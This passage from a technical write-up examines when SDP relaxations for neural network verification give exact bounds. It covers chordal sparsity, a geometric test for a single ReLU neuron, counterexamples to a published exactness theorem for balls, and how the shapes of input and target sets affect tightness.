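Both are positive semidefinite, and their entries for x and z₂ cancel when we add them.

*Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (Xue, Lindemann and Alur, 2022) proves that a lossless split exists for every quadratic safety condition. According to the paper, earlier work by Newton and Papachristodoulou had only conjectured that the matrix was chordal, and had excluded conditions that link inputs to outputs. In the paper's tests on networks trained to predict the motion of a cart balancing a pole, the split versions scaled much better than the original SDP and were just as accurate.

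For the collision-avoidance networks, the extra link makes the largest matrix in the split only slightly larger. These networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the full matrix has 306 rows. Without the link, it splits into one matrix of 56 rows and five of 101. With the link, we can add x to every clique, which gives five matrices of 106 rows. If there are many inputs and the last hidden layer is small, it is better to add that layer instead. In either case, splitting adds unknowns, because the solver has to determine how to divide the entries that two matrices share.

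The choice of neuron constraints affects sparsity more than the shape of the input set does. Xue and colleagues show that the same split works with constraints between adjacent layers. It does not work with constraints that link neurons in distant layers, even though Fazlyab and colleagues found such constraints useful in deep networks.

The input block can also be sparse. The matrix P of a box, ball or axis-aligned ellipsoid has no products of two different inputs. If the neuron constraints have none either, the matrix for one hidden layer splits into one piece per input, each containing that input, all the neurons and the constant. With 784 inputs and 20 neurons, each piece has 22 rows, compared with 805 for the full matrix. Tilted ellipsoids, facet products, the extra products of a box and quadratic limits on pre-activations generally destroy this structure.

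### A geometric test for one neuron

The SDP's bound is exact for some networks and input sets, and several theorems give conditions under which this happens. They build on a geometric idea from *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020).

Every positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products between vectors. For one neuron y = max(0, x), let the vectors e, v_x and v_y stand for 1, x and y. Then ⟨x⟩ = e·v_x, ⟨xy⟩ = v_x·v_y, and e has length 1. If e points up, ⟨x⟩ and ⟨y⟩ are the heights of v_x and v_y. The moment matrix has rank one exactly when v_x and v_y lie on the vertical line through e, in which case it describes an actual input and output. The goal of the proofs is therefore to show that some optimal solution is collinear, meaning that all its vectors lie on this line.

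The neuron equation ⟨y²⟩ = ⟨xy⟩ puts v_y on a sphere that has the segment from the origin to v_x as its diameter. The top of this sphere has height

½(⟨x⟩ + ‖v_x‖),

so this is the largest possible ⟨y⟩ for a given v_x. If x ranges over an interval with center c and half-width r, the input constraint puts v_x in a ball of radius r around the point ce. The SDP's upper bound is therefore half the largest value of height plus length in that ball.

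If c ≥ 0, the highest point of the ball is also the farthest from the origin and lies on the vertical line, so the bound is exact. If c < 0, moving v_x sideways from the highest point reduces its height but can increase its length by more. The gain in length is larger when r < 2|c|, and the bound is then r²/(4|c|) instead of the true maximum. For an interval [l, u] with l < 0, the bound is exact whenever u is at least |l|/3.

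| Interval for x | True maximum of y | SDP bound |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 1 | 1 |
| [−3, 1] | 1 | 1 |
| [−4, 1] | 1 | 1.04 |
| [−10, 1] | 1 | 1.68 |
| [−2, 0] | 0 | 0.25 |

The lower bound on y is always exact for one neuron. Local bounds would close all the gaps in the table.

Azuma and colleagues (2025) prove that the SDP is exact for one neuron if the pre-activation is nonnegative at the center of the input interval. This condition is not necessary, since the bound is also exact for the interval [−3, 1], whose center is −1.

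### Boxes and balls with one hidden layer

For a box, the theorem of Azuma and colleagues requires the weight matrix to be the identity, but rescaling the inputs extends the theorem to diagonal matrices. The SDP then separates into one problem per neuron, as in the section on boxes. For a linear combination of the outputs, the bound is exact if every neuron with a positive coefficient passes the test above. Neurons with negative coefficients need no test because only their lower bounds matter.

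Few trained networks have diagonal weights, and the conclusion can fail when neurons share inputs. In the two-neuron example from the first section, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the square [−1, 1]², both pre-activations are zero at the center, so each neuron passes the test, but the SDP bound on the sum is loose.

For a ball, the paper claims much more: that the SDP is exact for every network with one hidden layer and every linear bound on its outputs. As stated in April 2025, this theorem is false. In one dimension a ball is an interval, and the interval [−2, 0] is already a counterexample. The SDP's certificate there is

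¼ − y = ¼(−x)(x + 2) + y(x − y) + (y − x/2 − ½)².

No better bound is possible, because the values ⟨x⟩ = −½, ⟨x²⟩ = 1 and ⟨y⟩ = ⟨xy⟩ = ⟨y²⟩ = ¼ satisfy all the constraints. The true maximum is 0.

The mistake is in the collinearity argument. For given neuron vectors, the proof expresses the best input vectors as combinations of e and the neuron vectors. It then replaces each neuron vector with its vertical part and concludes that the inputs stay within the ball. But it keeps the coefficients fixed, although they depend on the neuron vectors. In the counterexample, v_x lies at distance 1 from the center −e, just within the limit. After the replacement, y = ¼ requires x = ¼, which is at distance 5/4 and therefore outside the ball.

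Requiring nonnegative pre-activations at the center would not repair the theorem. Take the unit disc and three neurons whose weight vectors have length 1 and are 120° apart:

(1, 0), (−½, √3/2), (−½, −√3/2).

The biases are zero, so every pre-activation is zero at the center. The sum of the three outputs never exceeds 1, but the SDP bound is 3√2/4, about 1.06. The moment matrix that attains this bound has ⟨x⟩ = 0, ⟨x₁²⟩ = ⟨x₂²⟩ = ½ and ⟨x₁x₂⟩ = 0. It represents the output of neuron i as sᵢ/2 + √2/4, where sᵢ is the neuron's pre-activation. Quadratic local bounds and the constraints that link pairs of neurons still allow this solution.

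A ball can give an exact bound where a box does not, as the disc of radius √2 does for the two-neuron sum. But no theorem here guarantees an exact bound for balls in general, so a user has to check for exactness by examining the moment matrix or comparing the bound with an actual output.

### How the target's shape affects tightness

Zhang studied how to find the smallest Euclidean change to an input x̂ that brings the network's output within distance ρ of a target ẑ. The input set is not fixed in this problem, and the unsafe outputs form a ball instead of a half-space. The SDP gives a lower bound on the size of the change, so every ball around x̂ with a radius smaller than this bound is safe.

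For one neuron with ẑ = 1, the SDP is exact unless x̂ ≤ 0 and ρ lies in the range

1/(1 + |x̂|) ≤ ρ < 1.

When x̂ = −1 and ρ = ¾, the output must reach ¼, so the true smallest change is 1.25. The SDP gives a lower bound of only √(21/16), about 1.15. With ρ = 0.4, the bound is exact.

Zhang proves exactness for one hidden layer under either of two conditions. The first is that the output at x̂ already lies in the target ball, so the smallest change is zero. The second is that the target ball is small, the input is not too far from it, and the weights are well-conditioned. When W is the identity matrix and ẑ = (1, 1), the second condition becomes ρ < ¼ and |x̂ᵢ − 1| < 1/(2ρ) for both inputs. For ρ = 0.2, each input must be less than 2.5 away from 1.

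Ordinary misclassification corresponds to a half-space, which is the limit of a ball as its radius grows to infinity. The theorem for small balls does not cover this case, and Zhang finds that the SDP is often loose there. In a test on a classifier with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, the relaxation was exact for target balls with radii from 0.07 to 0.4 and from 60 upward, but loose between 0.4 and 60. Even the larger balls only approximate the half-space.

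Depth reduces tightness more than the shape of the target does. On a convolutional network, Zhang solved 1,000 problems for each setting and checked whether the solution had rank one. The success rate reached 100% with one layer and was 0% with two or more. One of the paper's examples shows why an additional layer matters. ReLU(ReLU(x)) equals ReLU(x) for every x, but the two expressions lead to different SDPs. Without local bounds, the SDP bound on the interval [−3, 1] is exactly 1 for one ReLU and 9/8 for two.

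### Tests that change only the shape

None of the neural network verification papers discussed so far reports an experiment that changes only the shape of the input set. Khalife and colleagues vary the number of inputs and the network's depth and width, but always use the same kind of box. The synthetic tests in Fazlyab and colleagues' paper on safety verification also use boxes as input sets.

The tests on the equilibrium network use both a ball and boxes on the same images, but the sets differ in size. The ball has radius 0.1, while the corners of the smallest box are 0.28 from its center. The share of certified images therefore depends on the size of the set as well as its shape. The comparison of output sets is closer to fair, because the same tests bound the network's outputs on the same inputs, once with half-spaces and once with an ellipsoid. The half-spaces did at least as well as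 the ellipsoid at every perturbation size.

A small calculation can isolate the shape of an input set. Take the two sensors whose readings differ by at most 0.2 and whose average lies between −1 and 1. Describe the possible readings by their polytope, by the smallest ellipse around it or by the smallest box, and compute the SDP's upper bound for a single neuron:

| Neuron | Polytope, 6 multipliers | Ellipse, 1 multiplier | Box, 2 multipliers |
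|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 2.20 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 2.00 | 2.83 | 2.20 |
| ReLU(x₁) | 1.10 | 1.42 | 1.10 |

Each bound is exact for the set that the verifier receives, so the bounds differ only because of the set's shape. The ellipse gives a much tighter bound than the box for the neuron that computes the difference between the sensor readings, because the ellipse can be tilted to match the relationship between them. The box gives tighter bounds for the other two neurons.
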